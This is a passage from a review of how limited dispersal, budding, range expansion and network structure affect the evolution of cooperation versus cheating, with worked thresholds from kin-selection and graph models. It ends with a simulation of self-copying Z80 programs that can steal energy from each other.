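Here eᵢ is how much the helper's own gene enlarges the group, e_g is how much the same gene in its neighbours enlarges it, and d is how much an individual gains from being in a larger group. If crowding is the main effect of a larger group, d is negative. Suppose c is 1, b is 1.5 and r is 0.5. Then br is 0.75, which is too low for helping to spread without the effect of group size. If eᵢ and e_g are both 1 and d is 0.2, the left side rises to 1.05 and helping spreads. If d is −0.2, the left side falls to 0.45 and helping does not spread.

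Platt and Bever expect microbes to benefit most from this effect, because many public goods let more cells live in the same place. *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that infects plants, is an example with unusually good protection against cheaters. It carries a small ring of DNA that makes infected plant tissue produce opines, compounds that only bacteria with the same ring can digest. Infecting the plant burdens the bacteria but increases their food supply.

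Room to grow doesn't always help cooperators, however. Kanwal and Gardner list models by Mitteldorf and Wilson (2000) and by Alizon and Taylor (2008) in which limited dispersal favours altruism because groups can expand into empty sites. But Lion and Gandon, in *Habitat saturation and the spatial evolutionary ecology of altruism*, found that more empty sites can make altruism slightly harder. Each site in their model is linked to n others and is either empty or holds one individual, which can reproduce only into an empty site next to it. When individuals seldom move and selection is weak, altruism spreads if

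((n − 1)/n) r̃b > c

where r̃ is relatedness to a neighbour multiplied by the chance that the neighbouring site is occupied. With four neighbours, r̃ is about 1/3 in a nearly full habitat, which puts the threshold at b/c = 4. As the habitat empties, the remaining neighbours are more closely related, but there are fewer of them to help. The second effect is slightly stronger, so r̃ falls, though not below 1/4, and the threshold can rise to at most 5.3.

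Altruists in this model also fill the sites around them, which leaves less room for their own offspring. Lion and Gandon call this the ecological cost of altruism. They also considered newborns that can take over occupied sites. Under one rule for who replaces whom, altruism can spread only when some sites are empty.

*Evolution as a result of resource flow in ecosystems* (Salahshour, 2023) found that the effect of limited dispersal on cooperation also depends on the food supply. In this simulation, individuals on a grid collect food, die if they run out of energy, and split in two when they have enough. Cooperators also contribute to a shared pot, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and divided among everyone on the same square. If individuals seldom move, cooperators form blocks and get more from their pots, but the blocks are crowded, so each cooperator finds less food. Low mobility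 therefore lowers the factor needed for cooperation to evolve where food is scarce, but raises it where food is plentiful.

Fluctuations in group size are not enough by themselves to make limited dispersal favour cooperation either. *Population Demography and the Evolution of Helping Behaviors* (Lehmann, Perrin and Rousset, 2006) examines groups whose sizes vary by chance. When individuals have too few offspring to keep groups at their largest size, helping evolves only under stringent conditions, unless living in a larger group is itself an advantage. When they have enough offspring to do so, helping can evolve only if it reduces the effects of crowding.

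### Breeders that survive and breeders that fail

In Taylor's model, all the adults die after reproducing. If some survive, they share the patch with their own grown offspring, which raises relatedness. Suppose each breeder survives to the next round with probability σ, and offspring compete only for the places of those that die. The relatedness between two different breeders on a patch (Q) then settles at

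Q = σ²Q + [2σ(1 − σ)s + (1 − σ)²s²]R

where s is again the share of offspring that stay, and R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)Q, as before. The first term is for pairs that both survived. The terms in brackets are for pairs with one survivor and one newcomer, and for pairs of newcomers.

With four breeders and 90% of offspring staying, R rises from 0.64 to 0.72 if half the breeders survive each round. The extra offspring produced by helping still compete only with other offspring, so a stays at 0.81. The number of extra offspring needed for each one the helper gives up therefore falls from 4 to about 3.1. A helper who produces 3.5 now spreads her genes, even though only 0.875 of those offspring are her own, fewer than the one she gave up.

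Grafen and Archetti's *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* (2008) concludes that selection favours altruism more when breeders help their neighbours have more offspring than when they help them stay alive. A neighbour who lives longer keeps a place that a relative's offspring might otherwise have taken.

Unequal reproduction, the exception Whitlock and Van Dyken pointed out, also raises relatedness, while the benefit of help still spreads over all the breeders. Suppose luck makes four breeders' success so uneven that relatedness builds up as if there were only two. In Taylor's count, this lowers the threshold to about 3.4 if half the offspring stay, and to about 2.7 if 90% do. Limited dispersal now favours altruism, because a lucky breeder's offspring stay together and make up more of the patch.

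### Leaving because the patch is crowded

Taylor also assumed that offspring leave with the same probability however crowded their patch is. Kanwal and Gardner let this probability evolve. If a fraction m of travellers die on the way, the best probability of leaving an average patch (d) is the one given by the formula at the end of the previous section. On a patch with P times the average number of offspring, the best probability is

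1 − (1 − d)/P

When dispersal depends on crowding, the same number of offspring stay on every patch and all the extra offspring leave. For example, if each patch has four breeders and half the offspring that leave die, 23% should leave an average patch and 36% should leave a patch that is 20% more crowded. If cooperation caused the crowding, the offspring it added no longer compete with relatives at home.

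Some of those extra travellers die, however. Including this loss, altruism spreads if

br − m²(b − c) > c

| Travellers that die (m) | Average share that leave (d) | b/c needed with four breeders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 |
| 10% | 66% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 15% | 1.9 |

With a fixed probability of leaving, the threshold would be 4 in every row. When travel is more dangerous, more offspring stay at home, which raises relatedness, but the extra offspring on crowded patches still leave. Limited dispersal therefore helps altruism. Kanwal and Gardner found the same pattern in 25 simulations, each with 50,000 breeders over 20,000 generations.

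Kanwal and Gardner do not yet have a clear example from nature. Many animals leave crowded places, but others prefer company, perhaps because a crowd is a sign of good habitat. In the model, altruism evolves less easily when individuals leave sparse patches more readily than crowded ones. Kanwal and Gardner suggest testing the theory with *P. aeruginosa*, since researchers can control both how its cells disperse and how thick the medium is. They also note that dormancy could reduce competition in a similar way by spreading relatives out over time.

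Whether offspring disperse might also depend on how cooperative their group is, as Prigent and Mullon propose in *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*. Their model often favours leaving cooperative groups rather than groups of defectors, because relatives in cooperative groups produce the most competitors. In one example with groups of four, a cooperator gives up 0.3 to produce a benefit of 1, of which it gets back 0.25. Cooperators die out if dispersal is unconditional, but cooperation can spread through the whole population if offspring leave more readily when their group has a cooperator.

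In Prigent and Mullon's simulations with 125 groups, the population remained uncooperative when 5% of travellers died. When 85% died, it alternated between full cooperation and full defection, but spent more time cooperating. More dangerous travel makes competition among relatives more intense, so relieving that competition makes more difference. The outcome also depends on how offspring respond to their group. If they leave more readily when it contains a single defector than when it has none, defectors can sometimes take over a population of cooperators.

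### Travelling in groups

Offspring that disperse alone leave behind their relatives as well as their competitors. If they disperse in groups, which biologists call budding dispersal, they can keep their relatives with them. Gardner and West argue in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding* that this reduces local competition without making neighbours less related. Suppose budding keeps R at 0.64 on the four-breeder patches but lowers the scale of competition (a) from 0.81 to 0.2. The threshold then falls from 4 to 1.7.

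The table tracks the two groups of 100 cells from the first section over several rounds. Group A starts with 90% cooperators and group B with 10%. In the first row, each group stays where it is and has room for only 100 cells at the start of each round. In the second row, all the cells mix before founding new groups. In the third, each group splits into buds of 100 cells with the same proportion of cooperators as the group, so larger groups produce more buds.

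| | Cooperators after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups stay, with 100 places each | 48.0% | 45.9% | 41.5% |
| All cells mix | 72.4% | 67.8% | 57.4% |
| Groups send out buds | 72.4% | 81.3% | 78.5% |

With mixing, cooperators gain only in the first round, because every group then has the same proportions and cheaters gain. Budding preserves the differences between groups, so cooperators gain again in the second round. But cheaters also keep multiplying in group A's descendants, and large buds carry them into new groups, so the cooperators' share has begun to fall by the fourth round. Smaller buds would delay this, because some would contain no cheaters by chance.

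*Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation* (Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues, 2009) tested the idea with *P. aeruginosa*, using its iron-scavenging as the cooperative trait. Limited dispersal did not favour cooperation, because it increased local competition as well as relatedness. This fits Taylor's prediction that the two effects cancel out. Dispersal in groups did favour cooperation, because relatives stayed together while competition became less local.

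According to Platt and Bever, siderophore production spread in this experiment only when productive groups had an advantage in colonising new places. Travelling with relatives is therefore not enough for cooperation to spread if every group sends out the same number of colonists, however well it has grown. In the example above, the cooperators' share would then fall just as it does in the first row of the table.

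The researchers controlled how the bacteria dispersed, so the experiment doesn't show how often budding happens in nature. Platt and Bever give dividing insect colonies and bacteria leaving biofilms as examples of relatives travelling together. But in 2009 they described the evidence that this promotes cooperation as largely theoretical.

### Expanding into empty territory

A population spreading into new territory can have both high relatedness and room to grow. Lineages separate at a growing edge (see the earlier section on colonies), so cooperators there mostly help their own kind. The extra offspring this help produces can settle on the empty ground ahead instead of displacing relatives.

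Yeast is convenient for testing this because some strains secrete an enzyme that splits sucrose, which the cells can't use directly, into simpler sugars. According to *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation*, about 99% of these sugars diffuse away from the cell that made them, so strains without the enzyme (cheaters) can live on their neighbours' sugar. But if the density of producers falls below a critical level, the whole population collapses. A few cheaters arriving before the producers would therefore struggle to start a new population on sucrose.

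Two teams published range-expansion experiments with yeast in 2013. Datta et al. found that cooperators became more common at the front of an expanding population and could outrun a wave of cheaters behind them. Van Dyken et al. found that cooperators lost to cheaters when the population couldn't expand, but became more common in growing colonies. There, the two types separated into sectors, and the cooperators' sectors widened at the expense of the cheaters'.

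These results depend on the population having room to expand. Once the space is full, extra offspring again have to displace neighbours, and the cheaters behind the front can catch up. Expansion also favours any strain that grows faster for other reasons, like the fast-growing amoeba cheater described by Inglis and colleagues.

### Cheaters that share the cost of travel

Limited dispersal also restricts cheaters. Cheaters that fill a patch may exhaust its resources and die there unless they can reach another patch. When each additional cooperator brings a smaller benefit than the last, Prigent and Mullon's model can produce a lasting mixture of full cooperators and full defectors, in which the defectors disperse more on average.

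Ibrahim (2022), in *The conditional defector strategies can violate the most crucial supporting mechanisms of cooperation*, simulated cheaters that cooperate only in order to travel. The agents lived on small patches of food that were far apart. Cooperators harvested half the food on their square, while cheaters took 99% and left little to regrow. Each run began with 80 agents, 90% of them cooperators. Moving between patches used 8 units of energy, while staying alive used 1 unit per step.

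When every agent used its own resources to travel, cooperators won nearly all 15 runs. The cheaters exhausted their patches and didn't have enough resources to leave. In one run, three cheaters were still alive when the simulation ended after 50,000 steps. Ibrahim then divided the resources needed for each journey among all agents of the same type within a certain distance. With six agents sharing, each contributed 1.3 units instead of one agent using 8. Cheaters won all 48 of these runs and the cooperators died out, although they could share resources for travel too.

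The simulation doesn't test budding, because agents shared the burden of travelling without having to move together, and even those that stayed at home bore part of it. The shortest sharing distance was 30 squares in a world 112 squares wide, and neighbouring food patches were 20 squares apart, so agents on several patches could share the burden of one another's journeys from the start. The result mainly shows that easier travel can destroy the protection that distance gives cooperators. It doesn't show what would happen if cheaters could share the burden only with companions on the same journey.

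The table summarises how each condition changes the balance in Taylor's model.

| Condition | Relatedness | Local competition | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dispersal between full patches | Rises as more offspring stay | Rises to match | Limited dispersal has no effect |
| Help before the young leave | Helpers still have sisters nearby | Still rises as more offspring stay | Altruism can spread, but limited dispersal makes it no easier |
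| Cooperation creates more food or room | Little direct change | Falls if the gain outweighs crowding | Usually favours cooperation |
| Some breeders survive | Rises | Unchanged if help only adds offspring | Favours cooperation |
| Breeders reproduce unequally | Rises | Little change | Favours cooperation |
| More offspring leave crowded patches | High if travel is dangerous | Extra offspring don't add to it | Favours cooperation, though some travellers die |
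| Budding dispersal | Stays high | Falls | Favours cooperation if productive groups send out more colonists |
| Expansion into empty territory | Rises at the front | Low while there is room | Favours cooperation until the space runs out |
| Cheaters share travel costs | Falls as the types mix | Cheaters escape exhausted patches | Can favour cheaters |

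## What does the shape of a network predict about cooperators and cheaters?

Individuals can be connected in other ways besides patches and grids, and theorists compare these by describing a population as a network. Each node holds one individual, and the links determine who interacts with whom and whose offspring can replace whom. The pattern of links is the network's topology. On a square grid, each individual is linked to four neighbours, while in a well-mixed population everyone is linked to everyone else.

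Neighbours usually play a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. For each neighbour, a cooperator gives up c and the neighbour receives b. A cheater (a "defector" in this literature) gives up nothing and provides nothing, but still receives b from each neighbouring cooperator.

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put this kind of game on a square grid where each player interacted only with its four or eight nearest neighbours. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* credits them with showing that this can be enough for cooperation to emerge. The scores on a grid with four neighbours show why, if b is 5 and c is 1. A cooperator inside a block of cooperators scores 16, and one on the block's straight edge scores 11. A cheater across the border scores 5, and the cheaters behind it score nothing. A lone cheater inside the block scores the most, 20, but its offspring settle next to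 it and soon have each other for neighbours.

### The number of neighbours as a threshold

Cooperators can survive on a grid. To find out how large the benefit must be, and how that threshold changes with the number of links, theorists start with a network of N cheaters, turn one at random into a cooperator, and ask how likely its descendants are to take over. If payoffs made no difference, the probability would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperators if the probability is higher than 1/N.

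Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that this happens when

b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours each individual has. The benefit must be more than twice the cost on a ring and more than four times the cost on a square grid. The rule assumes that the population is much larger than k and that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly.

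The reason is clearest when a cooperator and a cheater compete for an empty place between them. Cooperators tend to have cooperators nearby, but Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that the cooperator has on average only one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the cheater has. That extra neighbour gives it b, but it loses c by helping each of its k neighbours, so it does better than the cheater only if b is greater than kc.

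They tested the rule in simulated networks of 100 and 500 individuals, running each case a million times. The rule held well for rings, grids and random networks, and slightly less well for networks in which a few nodes have many more links than the rest. In the smaller networks, the benefit had to be somewhat larger than the rule predicts.

An earlier model by van Baalen and Rand, which also allows empty nodes, implies that a few cooperators can start spreading only above a threshold of k²/(k − 1). With four neighbours, the threshold is 5.3, the same as the highest threshold in Lion and Gandon's model.

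### Two update rules, two opposite answers

The rule b/c > k depends on how individuals replace each other, which theorists call the update rule. Two update rules are common.

Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. Those with higher payoffs are more likely to win it. Under birth-death updating, all individuals in the network compete to reproduce, and those with higher payoffs are again more likely to win. The winner then replaces a random neighbour with its offspring.

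The two rules sound almost the same, but only the first can favour cooperators. To see why, suppose a ring contains one unbroken row of cooperators and one of cheaters, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Individual | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with two cooperating neighbours | 2b − 2c | 4 |
| Cooperator at the border | b − 2c | 1 |
| Cheater at the border | b | 3 |
| Cheater with two cheating neighbours | 0 | 0 |

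Under death-birth updating, the border moves only when one of the two individuals beside it dies. If the border cheater dies, the border cooperator (payoff 1) competes for its place with the next cheater along (payoff 0). If the border cooperator dies, the next cooperator along (payoff 4) competes with the border cheater (payoff 3). In both cases the cooperator's payoff exceeds the cheater's by b − 2c, so the row of cooperators tends to grow whenever b/c is above 2.

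Under birth-death updating, the border moves only when one of the two individuals beside it reproduces and its offspring replaces the other. The cooperator at the border has a payoff of 1 and the cheater 3. Raising b to 100 raises these payoffs to 98 and 100, but the cheater is still ahead by 2c. The cooperators with the highest payoffs are further inside the row, where their offspring can only replace other cooperators.

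*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extended this result to every network in which all individuals have the same number of neighbours. Under birth-death updating, weak selection never favours cooperation on such a network, however the cooperators and cheaters are arranged at the start.

Individuals can also copy each other's behaviour instead of reproducing. In one rule, a randomly chosen individual either keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour, and is more likely to keep or copy a successful strategy. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that this raises the threshold to k + 2. On the ring the threshold is 4, because a border cheater's own high payoff now makes it more likely to stay a cheater.

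### Where the competition falls

In *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, Taylor, Day and Wild (2007) explained the difference between the rules by asking who loses when a helped neighbour has more offspring. Taylor had asked the same question about patches.

Under birth-death updating, help makes the recipient more likely to reproduce, and its offspring then replaces one of the recipient's neighbours. The helper is one of these neighbours, so on average they are more closely related to the helper than the recipient is, and their losses cancel the benefit of helping.

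Under death-birth updating, help matters only after one of the recipient's neighbours dies. The recipient then competes for the empty place with that neighbour's other neighbours, who are two steps from the recipient. These competitors are no more closely related to the helper than the recipient is, so some of the benefit can remain despite the competition.

For networks that look the same from every node, Taylor and colleagues worked out the overall effect of helping, W, which must be positive for cooperation to spread:

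birth-death: W = −b − c(N − 1)

death-birth: W = b(Nd − 2) − c(N − 2)

Here d is the probability that the helper's next offspring would replace the individual it helps. The first formula has no term for the network, so the result is the same as in a well-mixed population. High relatedness among neighbours makes no difference, just as it made none on Taylor's patches.

In *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, Grafen and Archetti work out how far away competition must fall to cancel the benefit of helping exactly. It must fall one step from the recipient if individuals die one at a time, as in both update rules above, and two steps away if all adults die together, as on Taylor's patches. Under death-birth updating, individuals die one at a time but competition falls two steps away, which is too far to cancel the whole benefit.

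Grafen and Archetti calculated how much competition offsets relatedness on a grid of 576 individuals. Relatedness between adjacent individuals is 0.55, so Hamilton's rule without competition would require a benefit of only 1.8 times the cost. Subtracting the losses of related competitors lowers the effective relatedness to 0.243 and raises the threshold to 4.1. The 1/k in the network rule is thus roughly the relatedness that remains after competition, which is less than half the relatedness a geneticist would measure on the grid.

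Grafen and Archetti also showed that the order of birth and death does not determine whether cooperation can evolve, despite the rules' names. When a random individual reproduces first and low payoffs then make a neighbour more likely to die, the result is the same as under ordinary death-birth updating. Cooperation can evolve when payoffs affect only competition among a few nearby individuals, but not when they affect only competition across the whole population. If payoffs affect both, the threshold is roughly twice as high, or about 8 on a large square grid.

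A biologist applying the theory to bacteria would therefore need to know whether a public good helps a cell compete for gaps that open nearby or makes it divide sooner and push a neighbour aside.

### What changes in a small population

If individuals help all k neighbours equally and can replace any of them, d is 1/k. The death-birth formula then gives an exact threshold for a population of N:

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

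| Neighbours (k) | Threshold with N = 100 | Threshold with N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| 25 | 49 | 26.3 |
| 50 | none | 55.4 |

In a population of 100, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour helping once each individual has 50 neighbours or more. With exactly 50, the denominator is zero. With more, it is negative, and selection can favour harming others at a cost to oneself but not helping them. If all 100 are linked to each other, the threshold is −99, so the harm to the recipient must be more than 99 times the cost to the actor. The limit depends on the share of the population that each individual is linked to, so 50 neighbours are not too many in a population of 1,000.

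Taylor and colleagues simulated networks of 6 to 20 individuals, each with three neighbours, and the formula accurately predicted when cooperators would spread. The threshold is 6 for two linked rings of five and 3.4 for two linked rings of 18.

The number of links also matters less if some are much stronger than others. Suppose each individual in a large population has one close partner and ten other neighbours. If all 11 links are equally strong, the threshold is 11. If the link to the partner is ten times as strong as each of the others, the threshold falls to 3.6, and if it is a hundred times as strong, to 1.2. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call the effective number of neighbours in such a network the "effective degree".

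### A formula for any network

In most real networks, some individuals have many more neighbours than others, and no single k describes them. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the threshold under death-birth updating and weak selection for any connected network whose links work equally in both directions:

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

Each t measures how long ago two individuals had a common ancestor. To calculate it, we trace their two lines of descent back through the network. At each step, one line, picked at random, moves to a neighbouring node, where the parent lived, until the lines meet at a common ancestor. If they usually meet after a few steps, the individuals are close relatives and have probably inherited the same strategy.

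The two individuals are at the ends of a random walk along the links, which is more likely to start at a well-connected node. The average time until their two lines meet is t₁ for a one-step walk, t₂ for a two-step walk and t₃ for a three-step walk. A two-step walk can return to where it started, in which case the time is zero.

The formula compares a cooperator with its competitors, which are two steps away under death-birth updating. The longer ago the two shared an ancestor (t₂), the more likely the competitor is to be a cheater, which avoids the cost of helping. The cooperator receives help from its neighbours, one step away, and the competitor from its neighbours, three steps away from the cooperator, so t₃ − t₁ measures how much more help the cooperator gets.

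In a network of 100 individuals with four neighbours each, t₁ is 99, t₂ is 98 and t₃ is 122. The threshold is 98 / (122 − 99), or 4.3, the same as in the table. With 50 neighbours each, t₁ and t₃ are both 99, so cooperators get no more help than their competitors.

A computer can find these times quickly, even for irregular networks. Allen and colleagues did so for 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 individuals. In 71% of them, a large enough benefit could favour cooperation, and the threshold was always higher than the average number of neighbours. But networks with the same average often had very different thresholds. Two networks of six individuals can have different thresholds even when their nodes have the same numbers of links, so counting links is not enough to predict the outcome.

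Cooperation did best in networks with strong ties between pairs. Allen and colleagues measure this by the probability that the neighbour an individual picks to interact with would pick it back. They also modelled a population divided into equal islands, with everyone on an island linked and very little migration, and calculated how large the recipient's gain must be, relative to the helper's loss, for helping to spread. For 100 individuals, the gain must be more than 2,401 times the loss with two islands of 50, 10.8 times with ten islands of ten, and 3.1 times with 25 islands of four. With 50 islands of two, the gain only has to exceed the loss. Helpers in this model get back none of the benefit they provide, whereas on Taylor's patches, selection favoured helping only because a share of the benefit returned to the helper.

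*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses the same kind of random walks for games whose payoffs change over time.

### One star, and several stars joined together

A star has one central node, the hub, linked to every other node. The outer nodes, or leaves, are linked only to the hub. No benefit is large enough to favour cooperation on a star, although the simple rule would suggest that cooperation is easy there because nodes have just under two neighbours on average.

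When a leaf dies, only the hub can replace it, so there is no competition. When the hub dies, the leaves compete for its place. Each leaf's only neighbour was the hub, so all the leaves received the same help, but the cooperating leaves also lost c by helping. This puts the cheating leaves ahead by c, however large b is. In the general formula, t₁ and t₃ are equal because walks of one step and three steps both link the hub to a leaf.

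Adding a single link can change this. The table gives the thresholds that Allen and colleagues calculated for stars with very many leaves.

| Network | Benefit-to-cost threshold |
|---|---|
| One star | none |
| Two stars joined hub to hub | 2.5 |
| Two stars joined leaf to leaf | 2.8 |
| Two stars joined leaf to hub | 3 |
| Many stars, with every hub linked to every other | 1.5 |
| One star with its leaves linked in pairs | 8 |
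| One star with its leaves linked in a ring | 7.7 |

(One caption in the paper gives 3 for two stars joined leaf to leaf, but the full derivation gives 2.8.)

Joined stars probably help cooperators for the same reason that separate groups do. Suppose one star consists of cooperators and the other of cheaters, and their hubs are linked. The cooperating hub gets help from all its leaves, so it has a good chance of taking the other hub's place when that hub dies. The cheating hub gets almost no help and seldom spreads in the other direction. Cheaters still have the advantage among the leaves of a mixed star, but a star full of cooperators can now spread to the star it is linked to.

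The stars also show that the rule b/c > k can overestimate or underestimate the threshold. The average number of neighbours is about two in the first five networks of the table, but their thresholds range from 1.5 to infinity.

Allen and colleagues also applied the formula to seven real networks, including those of dolphins that often associate, macaques that groom each other, and human friends and co-workers. For zebras and wild asses, the result depended on how the researchers defined a link. When they counted every observed association, both populations behaved like well-mixed ones. When they gave much more weight to associations that occurred more often than chance would predict, the networks could promote cooperation.

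### Helping some neighbours and competing with others

In the models so far, individuals help the same neighbours that they can replace. In nature, these two groups often differ. A siderophore may reach cells far away, while a daughter cell can take only a place next to its mother. *Breaking the Symmetry Between Interaction and Replacement in Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) therefore uses two networks with the same nodes. The interaction network determines who helps whom, and the replacement network determines who can replace whom.

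If each individual has h neighbours in the interaction network and g in the replacement network, and l of them are the same individuals, death-birth updating favours cooperation in a large population when

b/c > hg/l

If each individual has four neighbours in each network, the threshold is 4 when the networks share all four neighbours, 8 when they share two, and 16 when they share only one. If they share none, cooperation can never spread.

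Offspring settle in the replacement network, so relatives are close together only there. A neighbour linked only through the interaction network is no more likely to be a relative than a random member of the population. Only a fraction l/h of the total benefit therefore reaches possible relatives, and this share must still exceed g times the cost.

Swapping h and g doesn't change the threshold, so cooperators face the same difficulty whether they help many individuals and compete with few or help few and compete with many, as long as the overlap stays the same. Simulations on randomly built networks fitted the formula well, apart from a small correction for finite population size.

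The formula assumes that individuals who are neighbours only in the interaction network are unrelated. This is too pessimistic for a colony of bacteria, where a cell may belong to the same clone as another that is too far away for it to replace.

### How much does "favoured" mean?

A network can favour cooperation without making it likely to succeed. In the network of 100 individuals with four neighbours each, cooperation is favoured when the benefit is more than 4.3 times the cost. If the benefit is five times the cost, and the cost is about 1% of an individual's reproduction, Allen and colleagues' formula gives a single cooperator a 1.09% chance of taking over a population of cheaters, compared with 1% without selection. A single cheater among cooperators has a 0.92% chance, so almost all newcomers of either kind die out.

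The difference matters over long periods, as populations switch back and forth between the two types. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, this population would consist entirely of cooperators about 54% of the time. But a mutation that breaks a gene is usually much more common than one that repairs it. If cheaters arise from cooperators 100 times as often as the reverse, the population would consist entirely of cooperators about 1% of the time, even though b/c is still above the threshold. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes biased mutation in a more complicated network model.

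*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) argues that the threshold provides only part of the information needed to determine which of two networks is better for the emergence of cooperation.

All these calculations assume weak selection. Allen and colleagues found that their thresholds were still accurate when cooperating reduced an individual's reproduction by 2.5%, about what experimenters have measured for a cooperative trait in yeast. For stronger selection, there is probably no efficient method that works for every network.

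Strong selection can also change which networks are good for cooperators. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* reports that when payoffs alone determine reproduction, cooperators survive much more often on networks where some individuals have many more links than others. Under weak selection, such a network can be the worst possible one for cooperators, as the single star shows.

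Most of these models also keep the links fixed. In *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023), a single cooperator was more likely to take over, and did so faster, on a network that changed over time than on a fixed one.

### Mutation that breaks up clusters

Networks help cooperators because neighbours tend to have inherited the same strategy from a common ancestor. Frequent mutation weakens this similarity, as clusters of cooperators keep producing cheaters with many cooperators nearby to exploit.

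Allen and colleagues extended their model to any mutation rate. For a very large ring, their equations reduce to

(b/c)* = 2/q

where q is the probability that two neighbours have a common ancestor and that no mutation has occurred in either line since. If mutations are extremely rare, q is close to 1 and the threshold is 2, as before. If 1% of offspring mutate, q is 0.87 and the threshold is 2.3. At 10%, q falls to 0.63 and the threshold rises to 3.2, and at 50% it is 7.5. (Half of the mutations in this model happen to produce the parent's type again.)

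Mutation rates in bacteria are far too low for this to matter much within a small group. The effect could be large when individuals copy each other's behaviour and often make mistakes or try something new.

The threshold can also be large when newcomers copy both a strategy and a set of links, as in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (2011). The paper's formula for large populations depends on how often newcomers fail to copy a link and how often they change strategy. In a population of 1,000 where newcomers copy 99% of links correctly, the threshold is 1.1 if none change strategy, 2.2 if 0.5% do, and 11.2 if 5% do. Unlike the results for fixed networks, this result is the same under death-birth and birth-death updating.

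### When having similar neighbours is a disadvantage

The thresholds above are for a game in which a player does better by cheating, whatever its neighbour does. In some other games, the best choice is the opposite of the neighbour's. The standard example is the snowdrift game, in which snow blocks two drivers' way home. If either driver shovels, both get home, which is worth b to each. Clearing the snow takes effort c, which the drivers split equally if both shovel. Each would prefer the other to do the work, but shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck.

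In a well-mixed population, whichever type is rare has an advantage, so cooperators and cheaters coexist. If b is 2 and c is 1, the population settles at two thirds cooperators. Clustering can reduce this advantage. A rare cooperator does best among cheaters, but its offspring settle nearby and cluster with other cooperators.

In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game. The result was surprising because space had mostly appeared to help cooperation in the decade of work that followed Nowak and May. Biologists therefore have to know which game their organisms are playing before they can predict what spatial structure will do. Cheaters that gain only while they are rare, like some of those in the earlier experiments, may be playing something closer to the snowdrift game than to the prisoner's dilemma.

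But structure can help cooperators even in the snowdrift game. According to the formulas of Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, which assume weak selection and death-birth updating, a single cooperator in a large well-mixed population is more likely to take over than a single cheater if the benefit exceeds 1.5 times the cost. If everyone has four neighbours and helps the same individuals they can replace, the benefit only needs to exceed 1.1 times the cost. This result probably differs from the previous one because of the strength of selection and the update rule, so neither the network nor the game is enough to predict the outcome.

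## Does interaction structure change cooperation among digital replicators and AI agents?

The network thresholds in the previous section assume that individuals leave copies of themselves and that those with higher payoffs leave more. Only some computer experiments work this way. A population evolves by natural selection when its members differ, offspring inherit the differences, and some types leave more offspring than others. In many experiments with AI agents, however, the same agents play a game for several rounds and respond to what happened before, without reproducing. These experiments can show whether agents behave differently when they keep the same neighbours, but not whether a cheater's descendants would spread.

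### Programs that copy themselves

The digital systems closest to microbes are programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory. Parasites had already arisen among such programs in Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) gave programs a way to steal from each other and tested whether stealing would spread.

The simulation starts with 16,384 programs, each consisting of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80 processor. In every round, it gives each program 24 units of energy and a partner, joins the two programs into a 64-byte loop, and runs both. Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and the program with more energy runs more often. If one has 60 units and the other 20, the first has a 75% chance of running the next instruction.

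There is no command for reproduction, so a program reproduces only if its code overwrites its partner with its own bytes. A well-designed program can do this in 11 bytes. The simulation then cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population. Random mutations keep changing the code. Self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes without anyone designing them.

An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner, but a fifth of what it takes is lost. Suppose copying uses 11 units and a theft takes 10. Each program's energy then changes as follows in one round:

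| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

The programs are in a prisoner's dilemma because each gets more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but both end up with less if both steal than if neither does.

Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it doesn't steal while copying itself. This is a weaker sense of cooperation than in the earlier sections, because such a program makes no public good and may still overwrite its partner.

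### Random partners or four neighbours

The researchers compared a well-mixed population, where a program could meet any other, with a square grid, where it could meet only its four nearest neighbours. As a result, a program's copies on the grid also ended up next to it.

When every program received the same amount of energy, stealing became rare both on the grid and in the well-mixed population, where partners were random, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether a grid can control stealing. Programs on the grid did have more complex code, by a measure that scores structured code higher than random bytes, and they differed from each other in fewer bytes. Both effects were large, at 2.8 and 7.3 standard deviations.

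The results differed more when the energy supply depended on a program's location. In well-mixed populations, programs stayed simple and had little energy. On the grid, efficient programs evolved first in the rich areas and later spread to the poorer ones. Grid populations ended with much more energy than well-mixed ones (a difference of 9.0 standard deviations) and more complex code (3.5 standard deviations).

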